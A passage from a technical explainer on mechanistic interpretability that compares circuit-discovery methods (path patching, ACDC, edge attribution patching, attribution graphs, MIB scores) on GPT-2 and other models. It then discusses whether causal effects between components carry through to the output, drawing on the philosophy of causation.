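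The demo missed these previous-token heads partly because its graph has depth one and partly because its two prompts differ only in the third name. That name comes after "went", so patching at "went" changes nothing.

### Counting the depth

The longest route in the resulting graph is:

previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) → induction heads (5.5, 6.9) → S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) → name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) → logits

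It has four edges, so the circuit has a depth of four. The route that starts from the duplicate-token heads has three.

These groups account for 13 of the circuit's 26 heads. The rest are the two negative name movers, three weaker duplicate-token and induction heads that act on the S-inhibition heads' keys, and eight backup heads, which copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues gave the total as 28 in their abstract for the ICLR 2023 conference. According to TransformerLens, one revision of the paper also replaced one backup head with another, which does not affect the four-edge route.

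The longest route has length four in the diagram, which leaves some edges out. Wang and colleagues found that later heads in the name mover groups depend on earlier ones in the same groups, so adding one of those edges could lengthen the longest route to five. Including MLP layers would lengthen it further. The researchers did not trace these layers, but removing every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the arrows between heads leave out some necessary computation.

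Wang and colleagues did not test every possible edge. They did not trace what influences the name movers' values, because those heads appeared simply to copy the token. They also did not trace the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to hold much relevant information. Both arguments are reasonable, but the diagram leaves these edges out by assumption, whereas the edges it shows were tested.

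### Does the wiring hold up?

Other researchers have found much the same chain in a larger model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the rounds of path patching, and the last heads in the chain were again those that copy the name. Tracing their queries back led to a set of inhibition heads, and tracing the values of those heads led to induction and duplicate-token heads. The head numbers differ between the two models, but the groups of heads and the inputs that connect them are the same.

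*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) recovered the connections without changing any activations, which is useful because a replication with the same method could repeat its mistakes. Their method runs the model once, treats each head's attention weights and each neuron's activation as fixed, and works backwards from the answer, dividing the credit among the components that contributed to it. For each connection they checked, the group of heads that Wang and colleagues had named appeared in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. The labels on the edges matched too. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, but tenth among those feeding the keys, where they appeared in fewer than half the cases.

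A component can receive high credit of this kind without being necessary, because credit measures contribution. Components in layer 0 received high credit whether or not the sentence posed the task, and the ranking excludes that layer, including duplicate-token head 0.1. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the sentences with three-name controls. The expected heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the controls, while the strongest unexpected heads appeared at most 19 points less often. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop was only about 15 points. For that edge, the path patching result remains the better evidence.

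A more serious doubt is whether a single circuit exists. Wang and colleagues averaged all their scores over many sentences, so an edge in their diagram need not be active in every sentence. In *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a companion post to the paper, the team suspected that the model uses subtly different circuits for different templates, because the logit difference varied by about 40% between sentences and they could not explain why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small's circuit depends strongly on the order of the names, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" produce different graphs.

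A member of the team also reported a direct test of the edges in a comment on the post. The test kept the connections drawn in the diagram and replaced the activations passing along all other connections between heads with activations from other sentences. When MLP layers could operate along every retained path, half of the logit difference remained on average. When only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit were allowed, 22% remained. Results for individual sentences varied widely around both averages. Breaking the edges in the diagram does damage, but the diagram leaves out much of what the model uses.

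Researchers still trace circuits backwards in this way. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) applies path patching in five stages, testing queries and values separately, and identifies 38 of a model's 672 heads. With only those heads, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for randomly chosen heads.

### Testing a whole set of routes

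Tracing backwards tests a few connections at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) instead has the researcher state which routes from input to output are important, then feed a different input into all the *other* routes at once. If the stated routes are sufficient, the output should stay the same.

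The difficulty is that routes overlap. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ goes to two places, to f₁ and straight to the end. Changing f₀ changes both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues get round this by giving each consumer of a value its own copy of it. The formula stays the same, but each occurrence of x becomes a separate input:

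G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each of the four routes now has its own input. The input x₀ goes straight to the output, x₁ passes through f₀ only, x₂ through f₁ only, and x₃ through f₀ and then f₁. A researcher can test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀'s output by changing only x₃.

For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its own, the original input is 1 and the replacement input is 0. The normal output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x₃ alone gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the route through both layers matters and the claim fails. Ordinary patching of f₀ changes x₁ and x₃ together and gives 2, which shows that f₀ matters but not by which route.

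Routes need to be tested as a set because testing each one separately doesn't show how important they are together. In the same example, changing x₂ alone lowers the output by 5 and changing x₃ alone lowers it by 8, but changing both lowers it by 9, not 13, because both feed into the same squaring function.

For real models, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report a proportion explained:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

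The unexplained effect is how much the output changes when only the routes assumed to be unimportant get the replacement input, and the total effect is how much it changes when every route does. A set of routes that reproduces the model's output exactly scores 100%, and a set that does no better than an empty one scores 0%.

### How much of an induction head the textbook account explains

Induction heads were a good subject for this test because Elhage and colleagues had already given an account of their wiring that other researchers had adopted. In the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". According to this account, a previous-token head records at "athan" that "N" came before it. At the second "N", the induction head's query matches this record, and the head copies "athan" to the output. The longest route in the IOI circuit begins with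 the same two steps.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. They identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They hypothesized that an induction head's query needs only the current token, its value needs only the token to be copied, and its key needs only the output of the previous-token head. To test this, they fed random text into all the other routes through the induction heads and measured how much the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, changed on 100,000 passages of web text. They used the absolute change at every token so that improvements at some tokens could not cancel damage at others.

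The claims did moderately well when tested separately, with the value claim explaining 64.1%, the query claim 48.7% and the key claim about 53%. When all three were tested together, they explained 28.2%. Each separate test left the induction heads' other two inputs intact, which hid most of the damage.

Three rounds of refinement followed:

| Routes counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
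| Textbook account | 28.2% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, where they pass on the relevant token | 48.6% |
| Also the tokens just before, in a window of three | 55.2% |
| Also the candidate token itself, in the key of one induction head | 73.5% |

Several first-layer heads attend to their own position. They add a transformed copy of the current token to the stream, and the induction heads apparently read this copy as well as the original. The first refinement added this copy to the hypothesis, which raised the value score to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6% but barely improved the key score. The key needed more context. At least one first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, which would allow an induction head to match a short phrase instead of a single word.

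For the last refinement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined the individual tokens the patched model got wrong. One passage mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk" by induction, while the patched model, with its weaker induction, did better on "Jazz". Elsewhere, the patched model did worse on names that had appeared before. This suggested that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting, which means it attends to any earlier token of a kind that tends to recur, whatever came before that token. For this, the head's key must depend on the token itself, a route that the textbook account excludes.

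The textbook account is right that the route through the previous-token head exists and matters, but it is one route among several. A researcher who tested only that edge would have confirmed it without learning about the others. The score also depends on how much behaviour an explanation has to cover, and this one had to cover everything the two heads do on ordinary web text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a much narrower task, continuing a prompt made up of "The organization estimates that", a number and a hyphen. Keeping two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the model's performance on this task, and keeping eight recovered 98.0%.

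A high score shows that a set of routes is sufficient, but not that it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters. If there are 100 voters, any 51 determine the result, so a set containing only those 51 would score 100% and omit the other 49.

Nearly every step in this work depended on a person looking at attention patterns and guessing which route to add next. This is feasible in a two-layer network with no MLP layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can pass through any one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP layer or around it. Over 12 layers, this gives 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes before counting token positions. Finding larger circuits therefore calls for an automated search, and most such searches score single edges instead of whole routes.

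## How automated methods build circuits and score edges

An automated search needs a rule for deciding which edges belong in a circuit. It can keep an edge if blocking it changes the model's output (an end-to-end effect) or if blocking it changes the component the edge leads to (a local effect). The two rules can select different edges. For example, an early head might shift where a name mover head attends without changing which name gets the higher logit, and only a local rule would keep the edge between them.

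Most automated methods produce deep graphs but choose each edge by its end-to-end effect, the same standard that component probing applies to single components. Some newer methods measure edges locally, then use the model's output to decide which ones to keep.

### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search that Wang and colleagues had carried out by hand. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts from the complete graph of a model and removes as many edges as possible without changing the output much. The researcher supplies prompts that pose the task, a corrupted prompt to match each one, a choice of components and a threshold, τ. The search then runs as follows:

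1. Run the corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Start at the output and take the edges that enter it one at a time.
3. Replace the value that the edge carries with the corrupted value. Edges that the search has already removed keep their corrupted values too.
4. Compare the output probabilities with those of the full model. If the gap has grown by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
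5. Move back to the next component and test its incoming edges in the same way, until no edges are left to test.

ACDC usually measures the gap by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model and H is the graph that remains, ACDC removes the edge from w to v when

KL(G, H without w → v) − KL(G, H) < τ

The threshold therefore applies to the model's output, and no step measures how much v itself has changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the test the same way and gives the logit difference as an alternative to KL divergence. Mueller and colleagues' survey also lists ACDC among the searches that measure changes in the output.

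The small network from the previous section shows how such tests can yield a deep graph. Its first layer, f₀, doubles its input, its second layer, f₁, squares its own, and both add their results to the residual stream. An input of 1 gives an output of 12, and the corrupted input is 0. For simplicity, let the gap be the distance of the output from 12, and set τ to 2.5:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Growth of the gap | Decision |
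|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ → output | 3 | 9 | Keep |
| f₀ → output | 10 | 2 | Remove |
| x → output | 9 | 1 | Remove |
| f₀ → f₁ | 1 | 8 | Keep |
| x → f₁ | 4 | 5 | Keep |
| x → f₀ | 1 | 8 | Keep |

The remaining graph contains the route f₀ → f₁ → output, so its depth is two, even though every decision depended only on the output. The tests still provided information about the wiring because each one blocked a single connection.

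The finished circuit outputs 9, which is 3 away from the original answer. This difference exceeds τ because τ limits the loss from each removal, not the total loss. In a model with tens of thousands of edges, many small losses can add up.

Because ACDC works backwards, it also removes edges that have only a local effect. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs cannot change the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too, however strongly they affect the component.

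Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that people had already traced by hand. One was for the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On the "Mary" task, ACDC recovered a circuit whose heads all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

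ACDC had more trouble with the negative name movers, the heads that lower the logit of the correct name. If the search measures the logit difference, removing these heads looks like an improvement, so the search drops them from the circuit. With KL divergence, any change in the output counts as damage, but even then ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

Hand-traced circuits are an imperfect standard because the people who traced them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Two test cases avoided this problem by using tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered their wiring perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs. In another case, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges into a component.

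### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge, which becomes impractical in larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effects of all edges together from gradients. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, credit the approach to Neel Nanda and to Syed, Rager and Conmy. They give the score of an edge from u to v as

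score(u → v) = (aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

Here aᵤ is u's output on the normal prompt, aᵤ′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and aᵥ is the input to v. The measure m is usually the logit difference. The first factor is the change that blocking the edge would make to v's input, apart from its sign. The second is the slope of m with respect to that input. This slope accounts for every route from v to the output, so the score estimates the edge's effect on m even though the formula includes only two components.

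Regardless of the number of edges, EAP needs two forward runs, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes. Node attribution patching (NAP) works the same way but uses the slope with respect to u's own output. By the chain rule, a component's NAP score is the sum of the EAP scores of its outgoing edges. A component with two outgoing edges, one strongly helpful and one equally harmful, would therefore have a NAP score of zero.

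Both estimates treat the network as linear, although it isn't. In the small network, f₁ squares an input of 3, so the slope there is 6. The edge from f₀ carries 2 normally and 0 in the corrupted run, so EAP scores it 2 × 6 = 12, but blocking the edge lowers the output by 8.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and normal values. There are two main variants:

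- *EAP-IG-activations* moves the internal activations. As f₀'s output goes from 2 to 0, the average slope at f₁ is 4, and the score is 2 × 4 = 8, which is exact.
- *EAP-IG-inputs* moves the model's input and lets everything after it recompute. As x goes from 1 to 0, the average slope at f₁ is 3. The edge from f₀ then scores 6 and the edge from x scores 3.

The scores of 6 and 3 differ from the edges' separate effects of 8 and 5, but they add up to 9, which is how much the output falls when both edges are blocked together. In this example, one variant recovers each edge's separate effect and the other divides the joint effect between the edges, so the two can rank edges differently without either being wrong. EAP-IG-inputs also takes less compute, because the other variant has to repeat the averaging for each layer.

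Mueller and colleagues note in their survey that gradient methods are not strictly causal, because they predict the effect of a change without making it. Once the edges are scored, the simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring ones, but these may not connect the input to the output. An alternative is to start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit built so far. The MIB comparison used the simpler approach for most methods, so the depth of those circuits depends on which high-scoring edges happen to form paths.

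### Circuits made of features

Attention heads and MLP layers usually do several unrelated things, so a graph of them is hard to interpret even if its edges are correct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from smaller units, the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. The autoencoders were trained on the attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The graph also includes error nodes for the parts of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reproduce.

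The sparse feature circuits method estimates each node's indirect effect on the output with integrated gradients and keeps the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold. It then estimates the indirect effects of the edges and applies a second threshold. Both thresholds apply to effects on the output, so the evidence for the edges is the same kind as in an ACDC circuit, although the nodes are finer.

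One test case was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should predict "does" rather than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Marks and colleagues found a small circuit with two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The researchers kept the circuit small enough to label by hand, so its 86 nodes accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

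Larger circuits did much better. Across four versions of the task, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because a single error term can carry as much information as a whole layer. The test began at layer 2 and set every node outside the circuit to its average value, but it left all the connections between the remaining nodes intact, so it is evidence for the choice of nodes but not for the choice of edges.

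The main application also depended on nodes, and a ranked list of features would have been enough for it. Marks and colleagues edited a classifier for professors and nurses whose training data allowed it to rely on gender alone. They removed the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

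### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, measures edges locally. It first trains a substitute for a model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

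To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term to the replacement model for the missing part of each MLP output. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly, and the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear.

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of node, namely active features, the token vectors of the prompt, error terms and output logits. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

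A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s. The weight w adds up the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without passing through another feature. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. If three features contribute 3, 2 and −1, for example, t receives 4 before its activation function applies. These numbers describe what happens at t and would be the same if t had no influence on the answer.

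Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and edges with a large direct or indirect influence on the logits. Indirect influence passes through other nodes. Suppose s supplies half of t's input, t supplies 40% of a logit, and s also supplies 10% of the logit directly. The share of the logit that traces back to s is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

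An attribution graph records local effects but shows only those that lead to the answer. If one feature strongly activates another that has almost no influence on the logits, the method measures that edge and then discards it. This still improves on a purely end-to-end score, because the weight of each remaining edge describes how its target got its input.

Freezing the attention weights creates a larger gap. An attribution graph traces the information a head copies from one position to another but not how the head sets its attention weights, so it doesn't show why the model moved that information. In the "Mary" circuit, the S-inhibition heads act by changing the queries of the name movers, so a graph of this kind would leave out the edge that determines which name the model copies.

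One of Anthropic's own examples shows a similar gap. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features for saying the first letter of each word. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting attention.

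The replacement model could reach the same output as the original model by different means, so they also tested predictions about intermediate steps. They changed a feature's activation in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. Few of the methods in this section include a test of local effects.

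### Neurons instead of learned features

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave evidence from Llama 3.1 8B that researchers could build similar graphs from ordinary neurons, without training extra networks. Earlier comparisons, including the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had used the output of an MLP layer, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

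They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which computes gradients through a linear approximation of the model and needs one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. Like attribution graphs, RelP freezes the attention weights, so this approach has the same main gap.

To score an edge from neuron s to neuron t, Arora and colleagues combine a local measurement with an end-to-end one:

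flow(s → t) = (contribution of s to t / activation of t) × (contribution of t to the output)

If s accounts for 30% of t's activation and t contributes 2 to the logit difference, the flow through the edge from s to t is 0.6. Ranking edges by the direct effect of s on t worked better than ranking them by the total effect, which includes routes through neurons in between. With the direct-effect ranking, about 100,000 edges recovered over 80% of the model's performance.

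The direct effect is also closer to what an edge is meant to represent. However, the experiment is weaker evidence for the wiring than it appears. As the paper describes the test, a neuron drops out when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and the remaining neurons interact as usual. The test does not block each missing connection separately, so a good score means only that the edges picked out the right neurons.

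The researchers also traced prompts about the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, they found 257 high-scoring neurons and grouped 23 of them into clusters such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of a different state, as expected under the proposed chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Because the researchers changed groups of neurons and recorded the answer, the results support the role of each group, but again not the individual edges between them.

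### Scoring nodes or edges on MIB

If edges matter, methods that choose edges should find better circuits than methods that choose nodes. MIB allows a comparison on the same prompts and corrupted inputs. For a circuit C, it defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model's logit difference.

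Faithfulness depends on circuit size, so MIB measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarizes the resulting curve with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. A circuit that performs the task well gets a high CPR, even if it outperforms the whole model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Performing either better or worse than the model increases CMD, so a circuit must include components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers, to score well.

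| Method | "Mary" task, GPT-2 small (CMD / CPR) | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B (CMD / CPR) | Mean of 11 tests (CMD / CPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.27 |
| NAP (nodes) | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.32 / 1.69 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| NAP-IG (nodes) | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.33 / 1.87 | 0.32 / 0.89 |
| EAP (edges) | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (edges) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.07 / 1.56 |

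The edge methods won all 11 tests on CMD. EAP-IG-inputs beat NAP-IG on CPR in eight tests, tied in one and lost in two, both multiple choice. NAP-IG had the higher CPR for Llama on multiple-choice questions, but its circuits matched the model's behaviour much less closely, so they must have exceeded the model's logit difference at some sizes.

Part of the edge methods' advantage comes from how MIB measures circuit size. It counts including a node as including all of its outgoing edges, and Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the node methods' poor results. The node methods could also select single dimensions of a component's output but had to send them along all of the component's outgoing edges, while the edge methods sent the whole output but could choose its destinations. The comparison therefore supports the limited conclusion that a task uses some of a component's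 outgoing connections much more than others.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found the same pattern in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, which examined how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. They limited faithfulness to between 0 and 1, so overshooting could not raise the score. Across four models and two kinds of prompt, the edge-based EAP-IG scored between 0.915 and 0.971, and the node-based NAP-IG between 0.602 and 0.714. They say this gap is to be expected because edges are finer units than nodes. They also suggest that pathways explain the bias better than isolated components do, but the difference in granularity could produce the same result even if the pathways were not the right ones.

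More exact scores for single edges do not always produce a better circuit. Edge activation patching blocks each edge in turn and measures the actual effect that EAP only estimates. It had the best CMD on the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. The method is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the worse result in Qwen. It also tests each edge with the rest of the model intact, and an edge's effect can change once thousands of others are removed.

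### Learning the ranking

Another group of methods learns which edges to keep by training on the output of the whole circuit. Each edge gets a weight, or mask, between 0 and 1, where 1 passes on the normal activation and 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a mask, initialized from EAP-IG-inputs, and averaged its scores with those of three EAP variants. Over three tests, this raised the mean CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 and left the mean CMD at 0.03.

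Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, went much further on CPR. Their method learns one score for each component or edge, and the scores rank them for circuits of every size. Each training step does the following:

1. Pick a random circuit size, k.
2. Turn the scores into masks that add up to k, with higher masks for higher scores.
3. Run the model with those masks and measure the logit difference.
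4. Adjust the scores to increase it.

Each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. The edge version reached a mean score of 5.6 on the MIB leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Because training changes many edges together, the scores can reflect how edges combine, unlike scores from testing each edge separately.

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' logit difference relative to the corrupted baseline is 5.6 times the full model's, not that the circuits are nearly six times as faithful. Training pushed the logit difference as high as possible, and the easiest way to raise it may be to leave out the parts of the model that lower it. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that favour the right answer, but it is a poor description of how the intact model produces its usual output.

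Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR because it has no upper limit and because large circuits dominate it. Circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of the range over which MIB computes the area. They propose a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit still favors the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count for more. Their method also did well on this measure. Compactness does not reward overshooting, but like CPR and CMD it depends only on the output, so two circuits with different wiring can get the same score.

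### When the right wiring is known

MIB includes one test of the edges themselves. Mueller and colleagues trained a small six-layer transformer to perform the "Mary" task through a circuit they specified in advance. They could then check how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | What the score is based on | Score for known wiring |
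|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | Output, estimated | 0.81 |
| EAP | Output, estimated | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Output, estimated | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | Receiving component only | 0.71 |
| Random edges | Nothing | 0.44 |
| Edge activation patching | Output, measured | 0.28 |

Even the best method ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. Edge activation patching did worse than guessing, even though it measures end-to-end effects directly.

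The result for information flow routes is the most relevant to the choice between end-to-end and local scoring. This method gives an edge a high score if the vector that one component writes is similar to the vector that a later component reads. It uses neither interventions nor the model's output. On the 11 tests that measure a circuit's output, its mean CMD was 0.61, not far from the 0.72 of random edges. On the known wiring, it matched EAP-IG-inputs, which had a mean CMD of 0.07.

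A method that looked nearly useless when judged by its effect on the output recovered the edges as well as one of the leading methods did, so output-based measures are an unreliable guide to whether a method has found the right connections. The evidence comes from a single small model, and similarity between vectors is not a causal effect.

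## Components that affect a later step but not the output

A component can strongly affect a later component without changing the output. Scores based on the output miss this effect, even when measured exactly. Philosophers discuss this problem as the question of whether causation is *transitive*, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses a counterexample to the transitivity of causation that he credits to Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, because the hiker would not have ducked without it. The survival depends on the ducking, because the boulder was already on its way and would have killed the hiker otherwise. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived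 if it had never fallen. Mueller argues that the same problem arises in neural networks, because ablation and patching test this kind of dependence.

The boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the hiker to get out of its way. *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (Halpern, 2016) gives a more everyday example with the same structure. Hot weather warms the body, which triggers the body's temperature control, and the core temperature soon returns to normal. It would be odd to say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature.

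### Cancellation in a small network

In this example, a network has four components, A to D, and an output y. The input x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

A = x, D = x, B = A, C = −A, y = D + B + C

On the clean prompt, A, B and D are 1, C is −1 and y is 1. On the corrupted prompt, everything is 0. The table shows the effect of replacing one value in the clean run with its corrupted value. The score is the clean output minus the patched output.

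| Corrupted value goes into | B | C | D | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge A → B only | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge A → C only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Component probing gives A a score of 0 because the changes in B and C cancel. The resulting star has arrows from B, C and D but not from A, even though B and C get their values only from A. End-to-end tests of the edges do find A, because each test blocks only one of A's two connections.

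Edge tests lose this advantage if the cancellation happens one step later. Add a component E, let C copy B, and let E reverse B:

A = x, D = x, B = A, C = B, E = −B, y = D + C + E

The clean output is still 1, but the edge from A to B now has no effect on it:

| Edge | Local effect of corrupting it | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | B falls from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| B → C | C falls from 1 to 0 | 1 |
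| B → E | E rises from −1 to 0 | −1 |

B depends wholly on A, but an end-to-end search has no basis for keeping the edge between them. Edge attribution patching also gives this edge a score of 0, because the slope of y with respect to B is 1 − 1 = 0. If ACDC used the distance from the clean output as its gap and a threshold below 1, it would keep the edges from B to C and E and then delete the edge from A to B. The finished graph would show B affecting C and E, but would have no edge into B.

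Testing a whole route would still find A. If a researcher corrupts A only along the route through B and C, and leaves E at −1, y drops to 0. But there are usually far too many routes to test them all.

In the "Mary" circuit, an earlier head could affect later heads but have a reduced effect on the output if it made both the name movers and the negative name movers attend to "Mary", since their effects on the "Mary" logit would partly cancel.

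### Is the missed component a cause?

Lewis (2000) would say that A causes y in the five-component network, because B depends on A, C depends on B, and y depends on C. On his account in *Causation As Influence*, one event causes another if a chain of dependences runs from the first to the second, even if the second does not depend on the first.

Lewis applied this to cases like the boulder by imagining a conflict between Black and Red. Black makes a threatening move, Red counters it, and Red wins. Lewis accepted that Black's move caused Red's victory, though he admitted to "some ambivalence". The move made no difference to who won, but Lewis thought this was because Black could choose only how he would be defeated. He also thought that historians trace a chain of events and conclude that its beginning caused its end, because nobody can know much about what would have happened over long periods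 otherwise. This last argument does not apply to neural networks, where a researcher can change A and run the model again to see what happens.

According to Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, Hall distinguished causation by production, which is transitive, from causation by dependence, which is not.

For networks, the most useful vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Woodward belongs to a tradition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that ties causes to manipulation: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. He separates two kinds of cause:

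- X is a *total cause* of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y, with everything else free to respond.
- X is a *contributing cause* of Y if some intervention on X changes Y along a particular route, while the variables off that route stay fixed at some value.

In both small networks, A is a contributing cause of y but not a total cause. Component probing tests for total causes and path patching tests for contributing ones, so the two methods can give different results for A and both be correct.

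Hitchcock's own test is close to path patching. He calls a route active if changing its first variable changes its last while every variable on the other routes keeps its *actual* value. In the four-component network, the route from A through B to y is active, because changing A while C stays at −1 lowers y to 0. In the boulder example, Hitchcock finds no active route from the fall to the hiker's survival. Suppose the model contains only the fall, the ducking and the survival. The direct route is inactive because, with the ducking held fixed, the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls. The route through the ducking is also inactive, because the direct route has no variable in between to hold fixed, and the hiker survives without the fall too.

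The boulder case therefore differs slightly from the cancelling network, although the difference depends on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose the model also has a variable for the boulder's arrival at the hiker's head. Holding that variable fixed while removing the fall leaves a hiker who does not duck and is killed, so the route through the ducking is active. Hitchcock requires models to leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously, and a boulder that arrives without having fallen is a good candidate. This requirement helps little with a neural network, because a researcher can set any activation to any value.

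### When a chain does carry through

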